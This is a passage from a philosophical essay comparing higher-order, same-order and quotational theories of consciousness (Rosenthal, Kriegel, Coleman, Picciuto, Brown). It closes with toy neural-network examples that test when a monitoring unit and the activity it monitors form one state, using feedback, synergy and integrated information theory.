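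That is a closer tie than HOT theory provides, but not the one Kriegel promised. A cinema needs electricity to show a film, but the electricity doesn't determine which film is shown, and the audience doesn't watch the electricity. If M◊ were necessary only in this way, the translator would need a headache to have her experience, but the headache's painfulness would not be what she experiences.

Weisberg and Rosenthal question even this limited tie. They argue that without the headache, M* would still make the translator aware of herself as having one, and that Kriegel should agree that there is then something it is like for her, because he accepts the transitivity principle. But they first state the principle as the claim that a state is conscious *only if* its subject is aware of being in it, and later as the claim that a state is conscious *when* its subject is appropriately aware of being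 in it. Kriegel needs to accept only the first claim, so he can require integration as well as awareness.

Rosenthal himself adds the requirement that the awareness must seem direct to the subject. But nobody can tell by introspection whether M* is integrated with M◊, so Kriegel needs an independent reason to think that integration matters to experience. Weisberg and Rosenthal are right to ask for one, but they have not shown that accepting the transitivity principle prevents him from giving it.

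### Coleman's claim that the variety is superficial

Coleman asks whether the vehicles M◊ and M* are separate, overlapping or identical, and which of the two has the content that determines what the subject experiences. Philosophers have given many answers to the first question, but Coleman thinks nearly all of them answer the second by saying that the higher-order content determines the experience.

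This is close to Weisberg's step 6, but Coleman uses it against both sides. He imagines that surgeons give a woman with blindsight the ability to have higher-order thoughts about visual states she previously could not notice. She looks at a red London bus and is delighted to consciously see it. Then something destroys the visual state, but her thought about it continues. On Rosenthal's theory, her experience does not change. Coleman concludes that even before the visual state was destroyed, she was never conscious *of* it, but only conscious *as of* such a state, as someone can be conscious as of a unicorn. On this theory, the operation gave her only a substitute for the visual state it was meant to bring into her experience.

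Rosenthal replies that Coleman's requirements for being aware of something are too strict. A person can be aware of a table only if the table is there, but she can be aware of it as brown even when it is green. The thought "I have a headache" is about the translator, who exists, and attributes a headache to her, so she is aware of something real even if she has no headache.

This guarantees that the translator is aware of herself, but Coleman wanted her to be aware of her headache. Normally, she can still be aware of the headache because it causes her thought, just as the football fan watches the match as long as the match produces the pictures.

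The agreement that Coleman describes is also less complete than he suggests. It clearly includes Rosenthal and Kriegel. Gennaro agrees that the concepts in M* shape the experience, but only if they match M◊. Coleman regards this condition as an unprincipled addition and thinks the rest of Gennaro's theory should lead him to agree with the others, but Gennaro does not hold their view. Van Gulick's theory has no separate M* whose content could settle the matter.

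Even the difference between Rosenthal's and Kriegel's theories is superficial only with respect to what experiences are like. It can still affect whether someone is having any experience at all, which matters to an anaesthetist. If a drug stopped only the integration of M◊ with M*, the patient might still be suffering on Rosenthal's theory but not on Kriegel's, entirely because they disagree about vehicles.

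### How to count mental states

Rosenthal treats the headache and the thought about it as two states because they have different functions. In a 2004 passage quoted in Raymont's *From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (2005), he writes that "distinct mental functions call for distinct states" unless there is some reason to think otherwise. The headache makes the translator irritable and slows her work, whether or not she notices it. The thought enables her to tell a colleague that her head hurts. Rosenthal also argues that a mental state and the thought about it can involve different attitudes. If the translator consciously doubts that she will meet her deadline, the thought that makes her doubt conscious has to be an assertion, and he finds it implausible that one state could be both a doubt and an assertion.

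These are reasonable objections to the view that a single vehicle represents both the world and itself. They do not affect the view that M is a complex, because a complex can have parts with different functions and attitudes, just as the chambers of a single heart do different jobs. Part-whole theorists such as Kriegel and Gennaro already agree with Rosenthal that M◊ is not M*, but they add that both can be parts of a third thing.

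Raymont thinks targetless cases provide the "reason to the contrary" that Rosenthal allows for. Suppose the translator has no headache but thinks she has one. She will presumably take an aspirin and turn off the radio. A headache that does not exist cannot cause these actions, so Rosenthal says the thought causes them. Raymont finds this suspicious, and argues that the more a thought does what headaches do, the less reason there is to deny that it is a headache. The headache would then be present after all, in the same state that represents it.

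But a belief can have some of the same effects as the thing it is about without being that thing. Someone who mistakenly believes that there is a burglar downstairs will call the police, as she would if there were one. The argument has more force for headaches, since many philosophers think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Even so, a thought that leads someone to take an aspirin may play only a small part of that role. For example, the thought might not wake her at night, or make it hard for her to concentrate when she isn't thinking about the headache. Raymont also wants the two contents to belong to literally the same state, which brings back the causal objection to literal self-representation.

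It is not obvious that anything settles how many states the translator is in. Rosenthal acknowledges that same-order theories raise this question but leaves it aside. Counting by function gives too many states, since a single belief that it is raining can make someone take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and bring in the washing. Counting by content doesn't settle the number either, since a person who believes that the bakery is open and sells rye bread may have one belief with a complicated content or two with simpler ones, and little seems to depend on which. We might count two states wherever one could occur without the other, but by that test both Rosenthal and Kriegel count M◊ and M* as two.

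A better approach is to ask whether the integrated state, M, has effects of its own, as Kriegel expects. Chemists treat a water molecule as a unit because it behaves differently from its separate atoms, and they do not have to decide whether it is "really" one thing or three. Psychologists would have a similar reason to recognise M, along with M◊ and M*, if it has such effects. Otherwise, calling M a single state would do no harm but would explain nothing.

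In his 2026 encyclopedia article, Rosenthal objects that a single state would still contain two factors, the awareness and the rest of the state, so it may be unclear why it matters that they form one state. This objection is fair if a part-whole theory includes only those two factors, but Kriegel's theory includes a third, the process that unites them.

### Whether higher-order thought theory needs only one state

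Ned Block's argument from 2011 threatens a collapse in the opposite direction. He aimed it at what he called ambitious higher-order theories. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, an ambitious theory tries to account for what experience is like, whereas a modest one accounts only for some other kind of consciousness. Block used targetless cases to argue that ambitious theories are incoherent:

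1. Having a suitable higher-order thought is enough for being in a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious only if a suitable higher-order thought represents it.
3. If the translator has a suitable thought that she has a headache, but no headache, she is in a conscious state by step 1.
4. By step 2, that state cannot be the thought, which nothing represents, so unless she has some other candidate, she both is and is not in a conscious state.

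Coleman thinks this argument fails against Rosenthal, who does not accept step 2 in such a general form. On Coleman's reading, Rosenthal says only that a thought must represent an existing sensory state for that state to become conscious, and he accepts that a thought without a target can make it seem that there is one. Weisberg (2011) responds by admitting Block's charge that he abuses the notion of what an experience is like. He argues that the theory explains the notion that matters for a theory of consciousness, and becomes incoherent only if one adopts Block's controversial alternative.

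More recently, Weisberg and Rosenthal have added that the translator will always be in some mental state, which could serve as the badly described target of her thought. Raymont had already objected to a similar proposal. If the only available state is a tickle, then the tickle would be conscious because she represents it as a headache, although she has no idea that it is a tickle. This hardly seems to explain how she becomes aware of her states.

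Part-whole theorists can avoid the contradiction more simply by rejecting step 1. If an experience requires M◊, M* and the relation between them, a thought without a target is not enough. They have to explain why it isn't enough, as Weisberg asks, but their position is at least consistent.

Richard Brown takes the opposite course, keeping the idea that a higher-order representation is enough for experience and rejecting step 2 for states that there is something it is like to be in. On his theory, M* itself is the state that there is something it is like to be in. Brown (2012) called this the Higher-Order Representation of a Representation, or HOROR, theory, and held that phenomenal consciousness "just is" a suitable representation of this kind, with no need for a relation to any other state. He rejects the view that M* is conscious because it represents itself, which would make him a same-order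 theorist. M* represents the translator as having a headache, and she need not be aware of M* in any way.

Renero and Brown (2022), in *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness*, extend Brown's HOROR theory to introspection. Traditional higher-order theories hold that introspection requires a conscious higher-order thought, and therefore a third-order thought. Brown's 2025 book has separate chapters on relational and non-relational versions of the traditional theory, which differ over whether consciousness consists in a relation between two states.

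Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Brown's theory there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain, which is an odd consequence. But they also suspect that the disagreement may be terminological, and Chalmers's test supports this suspicion. Brown and Rosenthal agree about when there is something it is like for the translator and that the content of M* determines what it is like. They disagree about whether to attribute this to M* or to the headache that M* represents. This disagreement is much closer to a difference in notation than any disagreement between Rosenthal and Kriegel.

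It also counts against the claim that Gennaro has merely restated Rosenthal's theory. Weisberg and Rosenthal explain what the translator's experience is like by the content of M* alone, even when M* is accurate. The post *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy* similarly says that the appearance of a relation explains the experience, not the relation itself. Gennaro and Kriegel explain her experience by M* together with a real headache and a real connection between the two, so they cannot be giving Rosenthal's explanation in different words.

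## Quotational theories, in which awareness contains the state it is about

Most part-whole theorists place a first-order state, M◊, and the awareness of it, M*, side by side in a larger conscious state, M. They have to explain what joins the two and what stops M* from misrepresenting M◊. Quotational theorists put M◊ inside the awareness, the way quotation marks enclose a word. If a birdwatcher's awareness of seeing a swan contains the seeing, the awareness can't occur without the seeing and may not have to describe it.

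### Kobes's requirement

Bernard Kobes proposed the basic arrangement, version 6 in Kriegel's catalogue, in *Telic higher-order thoughts and Moore's paradox* (1995). In a passage that Kriegel quotes, Kobes calls his condition a "token constituency requirement". A token is a particular instance of a type, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter "a". The birdwatcher's thought must therefore contain the particular visual state she is in now, not another state of the same type.

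Kriegel objected that all conscious life would then take place on "the second floor". Even while the birdwatcher is absorbed in the swan, her conscious state would be a thought about her own mind.

This assumes that being in a second-order state must feel like thinking about one's own mind. But the sentence 'He shouted, "There's a swan!"' is about someone's words and still contains a sentence about a swan. Picciuto accepts that the higher-order thought is the conscious state, and holds that the visual state inside it still represents the swan. Coleman treats the second-order structure as only the vehicle of the experience, and says the birdwatcher is conscious only of the state that structure contains. If either is right, her experience can have a second-order structure and still present her with a swan.

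### How a thought could quote an experience

A quotation contains a sample of what it is about, unlike the word "Paris", which contains no part of the city. In the sentence '"Swan" has four letters', the quotation marks enclose a token of the word, which the writer uses to describe the type. Philosophers disagree about how quotation works, but readers follow it easily, even when the quoted word is new to them.

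The sample need not be a word. Katalin Balog jokes that if we put a cat between quotation marks, everyone would understand that we meant cats. Kriegel's example, which Coleman borrows, is a bridge with "under construction" painted on it. A driver crossing it thinks, "This bridge is under construction." The paint supplies only the last two words, and the bridge itself is the subject. Kriegel calls this a display sentence. The bridge has this role only because of the words on it, since a bare bridge isn't a statement about anything.

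David Papineau used quotation in 2002 to defend physicalism, the view that everything is physical, including the mind. Opponents of physicalism often appeal to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, so the physical facts seem to have left something out. As Picciuto explains, Papineau traced this impression to the special concepts we use to think about experiences. They have the form THE EXPERIENCE (blank), and an actual or imagined experience fills the blank. Mary cannot form such a concept of seeing red until she has an experience of red to put in it. She also can't derive it from her physical concepts, because none of them contain experiences. Papineau gave up this account in 2007, but in 2012 Balog defended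 a similar one, in which a mental mechanism turns an experience into a concept that refers to it or to its type.

### Picciuto's completed concept

Papineau and Balog wanted to explain how people think about experiences that are already conscious. Picciuto sees no reason why the mind could quote only conscious experiences. Unconscious perceptions guide many of our actions, and he proposes that a perception becomes conscious when the mind quotes it. His dissertation, *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, summarizes this as "to be conscious is to be mentally quoted".

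On his account, the birdwatcher comes to see the swan consciously in four steps:

1. Her visual system forms M◊, an unconscious state that represents a white swan.
2. She applies to it a concept of the form THE STATE (blank). The part of the concept that surrounds the blank is M*.
3. M◊ itself fills the blank, so the completed thought, M, contains M◊ and not a copy or description of it.
4. M represents M◊ as a state that she is in, and M is her conscious state.

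Picciuto suggests that a person's mind-reading system may simply treat any state that reaches it as her own, so she doesn't have to say "my state" to herself. The frame, THE STATE (blank), could be innate or learned, but only perception, memory or imagination can fill it.

Kriegel has to bind a perception to a separate representation of it, but in Picciuto's theory there is no representation of M◊ until M◊ fills the blank. Applying the concept is what unites the two parts, and Picciuto thinks this satisfies Kriegel's demand for something psychologically real.

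He also thinks that Papineau's answer about Mary still works. In her room, Mary already quotes her perceptions of black and white. Outside, she quotes a perception of red for the first time, and this makes the perception conscious. She can then quote that conscious state and think, "So that's what it's like."

However, Papineau's concepts contained experiences that already felt like something, so it was unsurprising that using those concepts could too. An unconscious perception doesn't feel like anything, so a concept that contains it can't get a feel from it. Papineau's work may show that a thought can contain a mental state, but Picciuto also needs quoting to make an unconscious state conscious, and nothing in Papineau's theory suggests that it would.

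### Why Coleman wants the state itself

Coleman turned to quotation because he thinks that, on other higher-order theories, people are never conscious of their own sensory states. He argues that the higher-order thought in those theories supplies everything the subject experiences and so hides the sensory state, as a velvet sheet hides a model rabbit pressed up into it.

Coleman (2018), in *The merits of higher-order thought theories*, gives a more elaborate version. A purple canvas hangs in a gallery. A camera films it, and a projector casts a lifelike three-dimensional image of the canvas back onto it. A visitor sees the image and comes away well informed about the painting. That night somebody steals the canvas, and the gallery hides the theft by projecting the stored footage. The visitor returns the next day and sees exactly what she saw before. She can't be seeing the canvas now, so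 Coleman infers that she didn't see it on her first visit either.

As with the football broadcast, the canvas was producing the image on the first day, so Coleman is denying that a reliable causal link is enough for seeing something. But in both of his examples the observer does see another object, the sheet or the projected image. On Rosenthal's theory, as Coleman notes, the birdwatcher is usually not aware of her higher-order thought. The thought therefore doesn't come between her and her visual state the way the velvet comes between the observer and the rabbit.

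Rosenthal objects that someone who is aware of a table doesn't have the table in her mind, only a representation of it, and he sees no reason why awareness of one's own states should be different. Coleman compares his theory to direct realism, the view that the table itself is part of the state of perceiving it. A direct realist would also reject Rosenthal's account of the table, so the velvet sheet example will mainly persuade people who already doubt that representing a thing is enough to be aware of it.

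Coleman does not claim to have refuted Rosenthal. He thinks higher-order theories seemed attractive because they were expected to explain how a particular visual state, such as the one a person with blindsight can't experience, becomes conscious. *Conceptualizing Consciousness* (2021) defends higher-order thought theory by rejecting the assumption behind this expectation, that consciousness has to be a feature of the existing states that give us our experiences. If that is right, the theory never needed to provide the explanation Coleman asks for.

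### Coleman's empty frame

Coleman gives the frame of the higher-order thought, M*, no sensory content. M* has a content like "This state is present", followed by a slot. When M◊ fills the slot, the birdwatcher becomes conscious of M◊, which supplies all the whiteness and swan-like shape in her experience.

He compares this to reporting a quarrel in which a woman called Florence shouted at him. To report what she said, he could repeat her words, play a recording, or ask her to shout them again. With a time machine, he could do better by going back to the quarrel and pointing at Florence as she shouts. Her own utterance would then be part of his report, so he couldn't misquote it. In the same way, M◊ is itself present in the birdwatcher's thought, so nothing needs to stand in for it.

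Picciuto treats mental quotation as an unusual kind of representation, which works like the word "this" but also presents the thing it refers to. Coleman thinks a thought can be about a thing simply by containing it. He denies that mental quotation is representation at all, because something already there doesn't need to be represented. He therefore rejects the third step of Lycan's argument, that nothing in the mind can be about an object without representing it. Picciuto accepts that step and tries to satisfy it without allowing the representation to be mistaken.

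The two also disagree about what happens to M◊. Picciuto writes that the completed thought "displays or activates" it, which Coleman takes to mean that quotation changes M◊ in some way. Coleman himself holds that quotation leaves M◊ unchanged.

Coleman's main objection to Picciuto concerns the frame, which Picciuto counts as part of the conscious state. Coleman infers that the birdwatcher is conscious of the frame as well as of M◊. If so, a second frame must quote the first, a third must quote the second, and so on. If the first frame can be conscious without being quoted, then consciousness doesn't require quotation.

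Picciuto could reply that the birdwatcher is not conscious of the frame, just as Gennaro says that people are not conscious of M*. This seems to conflict with Picciuto's own complaint that, on Kriegel's theory, a conscious state could include a representation of a circle that its subject was completely unaware of. But the cases differ, because the representation of the circle is the state whose consciousness the theory is supposed to explain, while the frame is only the means by which a state becomes conscious.

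### Whether a quotation can be wrong

Picciuto calls a mismatch between M* and M◊ theoretically impossible on his account, because the higher-order representation partly consists of the state it represents.

That reason is not enough by itself. The phrase 'the French word "swan"' contains the word it is about and still misdescribes it. Similarly, a concept of the form THE PAIN (blank) could contain a tickle and misdescribe it as a pain. Containing M◊ determines which state the thought is about, but the thought avoids misdescribing M◊ only because THE STATE (blank) hardly describes it. Picciuto therefore has to say that only thin frames like this one make states conscious, and that richer concepts are applied later.

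Coleman openly relies on the thinness of the frame, and he locates mistakes about our own sensations in later thoughts. A dental patient may feel the cold of a needle, expect pain, and flinch as if she were in pain. On Coleman's account, she experiences cold, and her only mistake is in how she classifies it. He must also explain wine tasting without appealing to the frame. If learning new vocabulary changes what wine is like for a novice, it must do so by changing her first-order states.

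Coleman then tests his theory with what he calls a nefarious frame. Suppose a frame with the content "The qualitative opposite of this state is here" quotes a state that represents red. Coleman argues that the person would either have no conscious experience or see red, rather than its opposite, green, because red is the only colour that any part of the thought supplies. He compares the frame to a sign that points to a chasm and reads, "The geographical opposite of this is here," which can't make anyone see a mountain. At most, the frame might give someone the false belief that her experience is distorted.

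This protects the theory but makes the content of the frame irrelevant. The completed thought concerns green, because "the opposite of this", applied to red, picks out green. If the person sees red anyway, her experience depends on which state the frame displays, not on what the completed thought means. A frame with the content "This state is absent" should then work as well as "This state is present". Coleman comes close to accepting this when he says a mere pointer, without any concepts, may be enough. That makes it easier to credit infants and animals with consciousness, but the theory now depends entirely on what it is to display a state.

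A targetless case would be an empty frame. Coleman says that an empty frame isn't a complete thought, just as empty quotation marks don't quote anything. Awareness is always of something, so an empty frame produces no awareness. He suggests that meditators who report experiences of nothingness really have a very diffuse sense of themselves or of the universe.

One might object that people can quote words that nobody said. Coleman imagines pointing at Beyoncé and falsely reporting that she had just said, "I'm so into you." He answers that an ordinary quotation uses one token to represent another, which may not exist, whereas a display needs the displayed thing itself. This is a better explanation than Kriegel's or Gennaro's of why an awareness without a target should produce no experience, because Coleman's M* has no content about colours and shapes when M◊ is missing. Their M* still has such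 content, so they have to explain why it no longer affects the subject.

An empty frame does have some content if it amounts to "This state is present". Lau and Brown suggested that a similar higher-order state, without a first-order state, might give someone a sense of seeing something but nothing in particular. Coleman needs a reason to think that an empty frame wouldn't produce even that. He could again reply that the frame is only a pointer with no content of its own.

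Coleman's theory makes a clear prediction about the person whom surgeons have cured of blindsight. If her visual state disappears while the higher-order part continues, he expects her experience of a red bus to stop, whereas Rosenthal expects her to go on seeing the bus.

### Rosenthal's doubts about mental quotation

Rosenthal answered Coleman in the same 2018 journal issue. He argues that quotation is a device of language, so we can understand mental quotation only by comparing it with some kind of linguistic quotation, and that none of the available kinds helps.

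On standard accounts, a quotation used to talk about a word is a single unbroken name. The word has no meaning of its own inside the quotation, any more than "cat" does in "cattle". If mental quotation worked like this, the birdwatcher's visual state would contribute nothing to her thought.

Direct speech seems more promising. 'She said, "There's a swan"' both reports and exhibits a person's words. But Rosenthal thinks it is unclear how direct speech does both at once, so the comparison would replace one puzzle with another.

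The third possibility is Kriegel's bridge example, where a thing takes the place of a word. Rosenthal calls the mental version splicing. He points out that the whole display sentence refers to the bridge, and that the bridge does not refer to itself. Similarly, a thought with a visual state spliced into it would have to represent the relevant visual quality to make the birdwatcher aware of being in a state of that kind.

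Coleman had already rejected the premise of this last objection, since he denies that awareness requires representation. He also suggested in 2015 that linguistic quotation might derive from a more basic mental capacity, in which case we shouldn't expect language to be a complete model. Many philosophers think that words refer to things because thoughts do, although nobody has fully explained how thoughts refer.

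Rosenthal is right, however, that being aware of a state differs from being aware of it as a state of a certain kind. Coleman's thin frame doesn't classify M◊ as visual, or as a perception of a swan. Coleman can say that the birdwatcher classifies it when she goes on to think about it. But he then has to accept that consciousness by itself gives her a much barer awareness of her mind than it does on Rosenthal's view. For Rosenthal, she is aware of herself as seeing a swan.

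Rosenthal also raises a dilemma about tokens. If the thought contains a second token of the visual quality, something must ensure that it matches the first, and mismatches become possible again. If the thought contains the original token, Rosenthal asks how one token can belong to both the visual state and the thought. Coleman plainly means the original token. Two things can share a part, as neighbouring houses share a wall, and one thing can belong to another, as a verse belongs to a song, but it is hard to say what this would amount to for mental states. Coleman admits that both the notion of mental quotation and its possible mechanisms in the brain need more work.

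Rosenthal doubts that a quotational theory is worth developing. First-order states must normally cause accurate higher-order thoughts, or we wouldn't usually be aware of seeing red when we look at red things. He asks why anyone should want a closer tie than this. He suspects that Coleman has taken over the first-order theorist's assumption that a state's sensory qualities cannot be separated from its being conscious. Coleman denies that he starts from the idea that consciousness can't be wrong. He says that this idea follows from his theory, and that his aim was only to get first-order states into experience. Rosenthal still has no reason to share that aim.

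### What containing a state could mean in a brain

Picciuto concedes that talk of nesting is partly metaphorical, since one brain state may not lie inside another in space. Even written quotation doesn't need marks around a word. We could underline the word or put a "q" in front of it, as in "qswan". His account depends on M◊ being a constituent of the completed thought, so that this thought necessarily presents M◊ and could not have presented anything else.

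Timing could serve as a mark of this kind. Picciuto objects to Kriegel that synchrony could just as well bind M◊ to a mistaken M*. That objection would not apply here, because a frame without sensory content has no colour or shape to get wrong. Synchrony between such a frame and activity in the visual cortex could therefore work in Picciuto's account even though it fails in Kriegel's, provided that it makes one state a constituent of another.

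Coleman wants M◊ to be literally part of the completed thought, and mentions two ideas from neuroscience. Todd Feinberg has suggested that the brain areas involved in conscious experience form nested hierarchies, in which lower-level elements remain as components of the higher levels and are not earlier stages that the brain can discard. Coleman is also tempted to adapt Hakwan Lau's model so that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex provides the frame and embeds visual cortex activity through the connections between the two areas. He doesn't accept Lau's own theory, on which the brain can mistake noise for a visual signal and produce a full experience without a first-order state.

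Connections from visual to prefrontal areas don't show that awareness contains the visual state, because Rosenthal can accept the same connections and say that they allow visual states to cause thoughts about themselves. It would be more informative to know whether the brain copies M◊ or uses the original. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts resemble a copy of a photograph saved in a document, which stays the same if someone alters or deletes the original file, although the thoughts may be less detailed than the original state. Quotation is more like a link to the file, where altering the file changes what the reader sees and deleting it leaves an empty box.

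If the brain worked like the linked document, the systems for speech and planning would get the swan's colour and shape from the visual activity itself, and M* would only determine which activity they used. Altering that activity while holding M* steady should then change what the birdwatcher sees. Rosenthal would expect no change until the birdwatcher's higher-order thought changed too.

The comparison with a link fits Picciuto's theory better than Coleman's, because a link contains an address that represents the file it leads to. Coleman prefers to compare M* to a picture frame, which displays whichever picture it encloses without referring to it. But enclosing a picture isn't enough to display it, since a picture in a sealed crate is enclosed but not displayed. Enclosure determines which picture a frame displays, but the frame displays that picture only because people can look at it.

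In the brain, other systems would have to take the place of the people looking. A possible objection is that these systems would already need to be conscious, since readers are normally aware of the words they see in quotation marks. Coleman replies that philosophers once thought representation required consciousness, and that Newton's critics thought only something with a mind could tend towards something else. Scientists made progress by dropping such assumptions, and he thinks we can try dropping the assumption that quotation requires consciousness.

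Coleman says that M* makes M◊ available to other systems and directs their attention to it, but that this is a result of display, not display itself. He leaves the mechanism open, as a science-fiction writer can describe a teleporter without explaining how it works. But we know what a teleporter would have to do, which is to get a traveller somewhere without passing through the places in between. The only sign of successful display Coleman describes is that other systems can use M◊, and global workspace theorists already explain that by broadcasting, without any higher-order state.

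## When a monitor and the activity it monitors count as one state in a network

Part-whole theorists disagree about whether M\* must exchange signals with M◊, fire in time with it or contain it, and nobody can yet check any of this in a brain. An artificial neural network is easier to inspect. Each of its units holds a number, and at every step the unit computes a new one from the numbers held by the units connected to it. A researcher can read every number, cut any connection and run the network again. This makes it possible to state exact conditions for two parts of a network to form one state, although a network could meet them without being conscious.

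### Three conditions

Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera, and a unit called h becomes active when there is a box ahead. Another unit, m, tracks h. If h is to be M◊ and m is to be M\* in a single state M, the network should meet three conditions:

1. m carries information about h, and the rest of the network uses it as information about h.
2. h and m stand in a relation that a researcher could break while both units kept working.
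3. When connected, h and m have effects that they lack when disconnected.

Rosenthal's theory requires something like the first condition but not the other two. The second is Kriegel's test for a complex, and the third is his expectation that integration gives new causal powers to the whole.

Using m as information about h is harder than it may seem, because m also rises and falls with the presence of boxes. Suppose dirt on the lens weakens h, and m falls with it. If the robot then drives on as though the path were clear, it is using m as a second box detector, but if it wipes the lens or relies more on its sonar, it is using m as information about its own vision. A researcher could find out which by lowering m without changing h and watching what the robot does.

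### A loop between two units

The simplest network that could meet the second and third conditions has two rules:

- new h = 0.5h + 0.4m
- new m = 0.8h

So h keeps half of its value from one step to the next and gets some activity back from m, while m takes its value entirely from h. Suppose the camera briefly picks up a box, which sets h to 1 while m is 0, with no further input. The table shows what happens with the loop intact and what happens if a researcher first cuts the connection from m to h.

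| Step | h, loop intact | m, loop intact | h, link cut | m, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Cutting the return connection leaves both units working. The value of m is still 0.8 times the previous value of h, so m carries the same information about h as before. But the activity in h now halves at every step, whereas in the intact loop it eventually keeps about 87 per cent of its value at each step. The connection can therefore be lost while both units remain, and the connected pair has an effect that the separated units lack. This is a small version of the crucial case on which Rosenthal and Kriegel differ, and which is very hard to produce in a brain.

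Once the link is cut, m only reads h, so h would still be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 if m were removed.

The longer-lasting activity does not prove there is a loop. A researcher could remove m and feed h a recording of m's values from the earlier run, and h would again go through 0.5, 0.57 and 0.445. h behaves differently in the two cases only when something disturbs it. If the researcher raises h from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first step, two steps later h is 0.502 in the intact loop but 0.47 with the recording, because the recording doesn't respond to the change.

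The loop also doesn't make m's information more immediate. One of Kriegel's objections to higher-order thought theory starts from the fact that a perception takes time to cause an awareness of it, which suggests that the awareness is not immediate. In the two-unit network, m lags one step behind h whether or not m sends anything back to h.

### Why feedback is too cheap a test

A thermostat and a heater also form a loop. The thermostat switches the heater on, the heater warms the room, and the warmth makes the thermostat switch the heater off. If someone cuts the wire between them, both devices still work, but they no longer keep the room at a steady temperature. The relation between them can be broken and they have a joint effect, but nobody would call them one mental state. The heater doesn't represent anything, so there is no M◊, and nothing uses the thermostat's reading as information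 about a representation.

The two-unit loop is hardly better. Because m is always 0.8 times the previous value of h, the next value of h is half its current value plus 0.32 times the value before that. An engineer could remove m, give h a slightly longer memory, and get the same behaviour from h. Unless some other part of the network uses m as information about h, m is just a delayed, scaled-down copy of h.

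Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether notebooks and phones can be parts of a person's mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the idea that interacting with a thinker is enough. On that view, they suggest, a pencil would think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds makes this mistake, but they accept that someone has to explain when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. They suggest that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents. In the robot, this might mean that when m and h disagree, the network checks and corrects one of them. The two-unit loop doesn't do this. If a fault raises m by 0.5, the loop spreads the error by adding 0.2 to h at the next step.

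Feedback also varies in strength. If we reduce the return connection from 0.4 to 0.01, h takes the values 0.5, 0.258 and 0.133, barely different from its values with no return connection, and there is no obvious strength at which two states become one. In a large network with many return connections, nearly every unit may be in a loop with nearly every other, so this test could treat the whole network as a single state. A useful measure would have to pick out smaller groups of units.

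### What synergy measures

One candidate is synergy, the information that several sources give about something only when taken together. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells us whether the results match, but the two together do. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, contrast synergy with redundant information, which each source gives by itself, and unique information, which only one of them gives. For the two-unit network, the information that h and m carry about the next state of the pair divides up as follows:

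total = redundant + unique to h + unique to m + synergistic

We can calculate the total and how much each unit provides by itself, which is its unique information plus the redundant part. That gives three equations with four unknowns, so we have to define one of the parts to solve for the others. A common choice is to set the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two units' separate contributions. As Riedl and Rosas explain, researchers have proposed many other definitions, based on requirements that cannot all be met at once.

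Suppose that h and m in the network start at independent random values and that noise affects every update. The figures below assume bell-shaped distributions with a variance of 1 throughout. With the common definition, the synergy is about 0.11 bits when m feeds back to h (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit) and zero when m only reads h. So far, synergy gives the same result as the test of cutting the connection.

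But the synergy would also be 0.11 bits if m affected h without reading it. The synergy shows that h's next value depends on both units, which is true of any unit with two inputs, and doesn't show that either unit monitors the other.

An older measure has the opposite fault. It takes the information that the whole network's present state carries about its next state, and subtracts what each unit carries about its own next state. Under the same assumptions this gives 0.41 bits for the loop, but also 0.30 for the monitor that only reads. The read-only monitor gets this score because m preserves some information about h that h itself is losing. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, show the problem with on/off units. A pair in which one unit copies the other's last value, while the other takes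 a new random value, scores exactly 1 bit. So does a pair in which one unit registers whether the two previous values differed, which is pure synergy. The two pairs are very different for a part-whole theorist, since even Rosenthal's theory allows M\* to get information from M◊.

The same measure can also fall below zero. Mediano and colleagues found this in a two-unit network much like this one when the noise in the two units was strongly correlated. They trace this to information that both units share, which the calculation subtracts twice. The measures compared in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) all rely on a system's spontaneous activity, which makes them practical for brain recordings. But without an intervention, it is hard to tell a connection between two parts from a common outside influence.

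Synergy and monitoring also conflict at a deeper level. Riedl and Rosas point out that parts which are clones of each other, or perfectly synchronised, can provide only redundant information. So the more faithfully m copies h, the less information the two together can give the network beyond what h gives it alone. A monitor is more likely to be both accurate and synergistic if it tracks something h does not already make plain, such as how reliable h is. The redundancy of synchronised parts also casts some doubt on Kriegel's suggestion that synchrony integrates brain states, though two areas can fire in rhythm without carrying the same content. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that synergy in language models is concentrated in the middle layers, but this does not establish whether any part of those models represents another.

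### The boundary in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), one of the two theories that the Cogitate Consortium tested, offers an exact rule for where a conscious system begins and ends. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents it as applying in principle to any system of units. The theory calls the systems it picks out "complexes", but it means something stricter than Kriegel does, so "IIT complex" is clearer here. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, find one roughly as follows:

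1. Put a set of units into each of its possible states and record how likely each next state is.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the set's current state most strongly specifies.
3. Cut the connections between parts of the set, in one direction or both, by replacing the signals with random ones, and measure how much less strongly the set specifies those states.
4. Find the cut that does the least damage, allowing for how many connections it severs, and take the smaller of its effects on the past and next states. This is the set's integrated information.
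5. Compare the sets. One with more integrated information than any set that overlaps it is an IIT complex, and it excludes the others.

IIT assigns a value of zero to a monitor that only reads h, because the monitor has no outgoing connections whose removal could make a difference. Marshall and colleagues argue that such a part does not help specify what the rest of the system does next. In this case, IIT and the test of removing the monitor give the same result.

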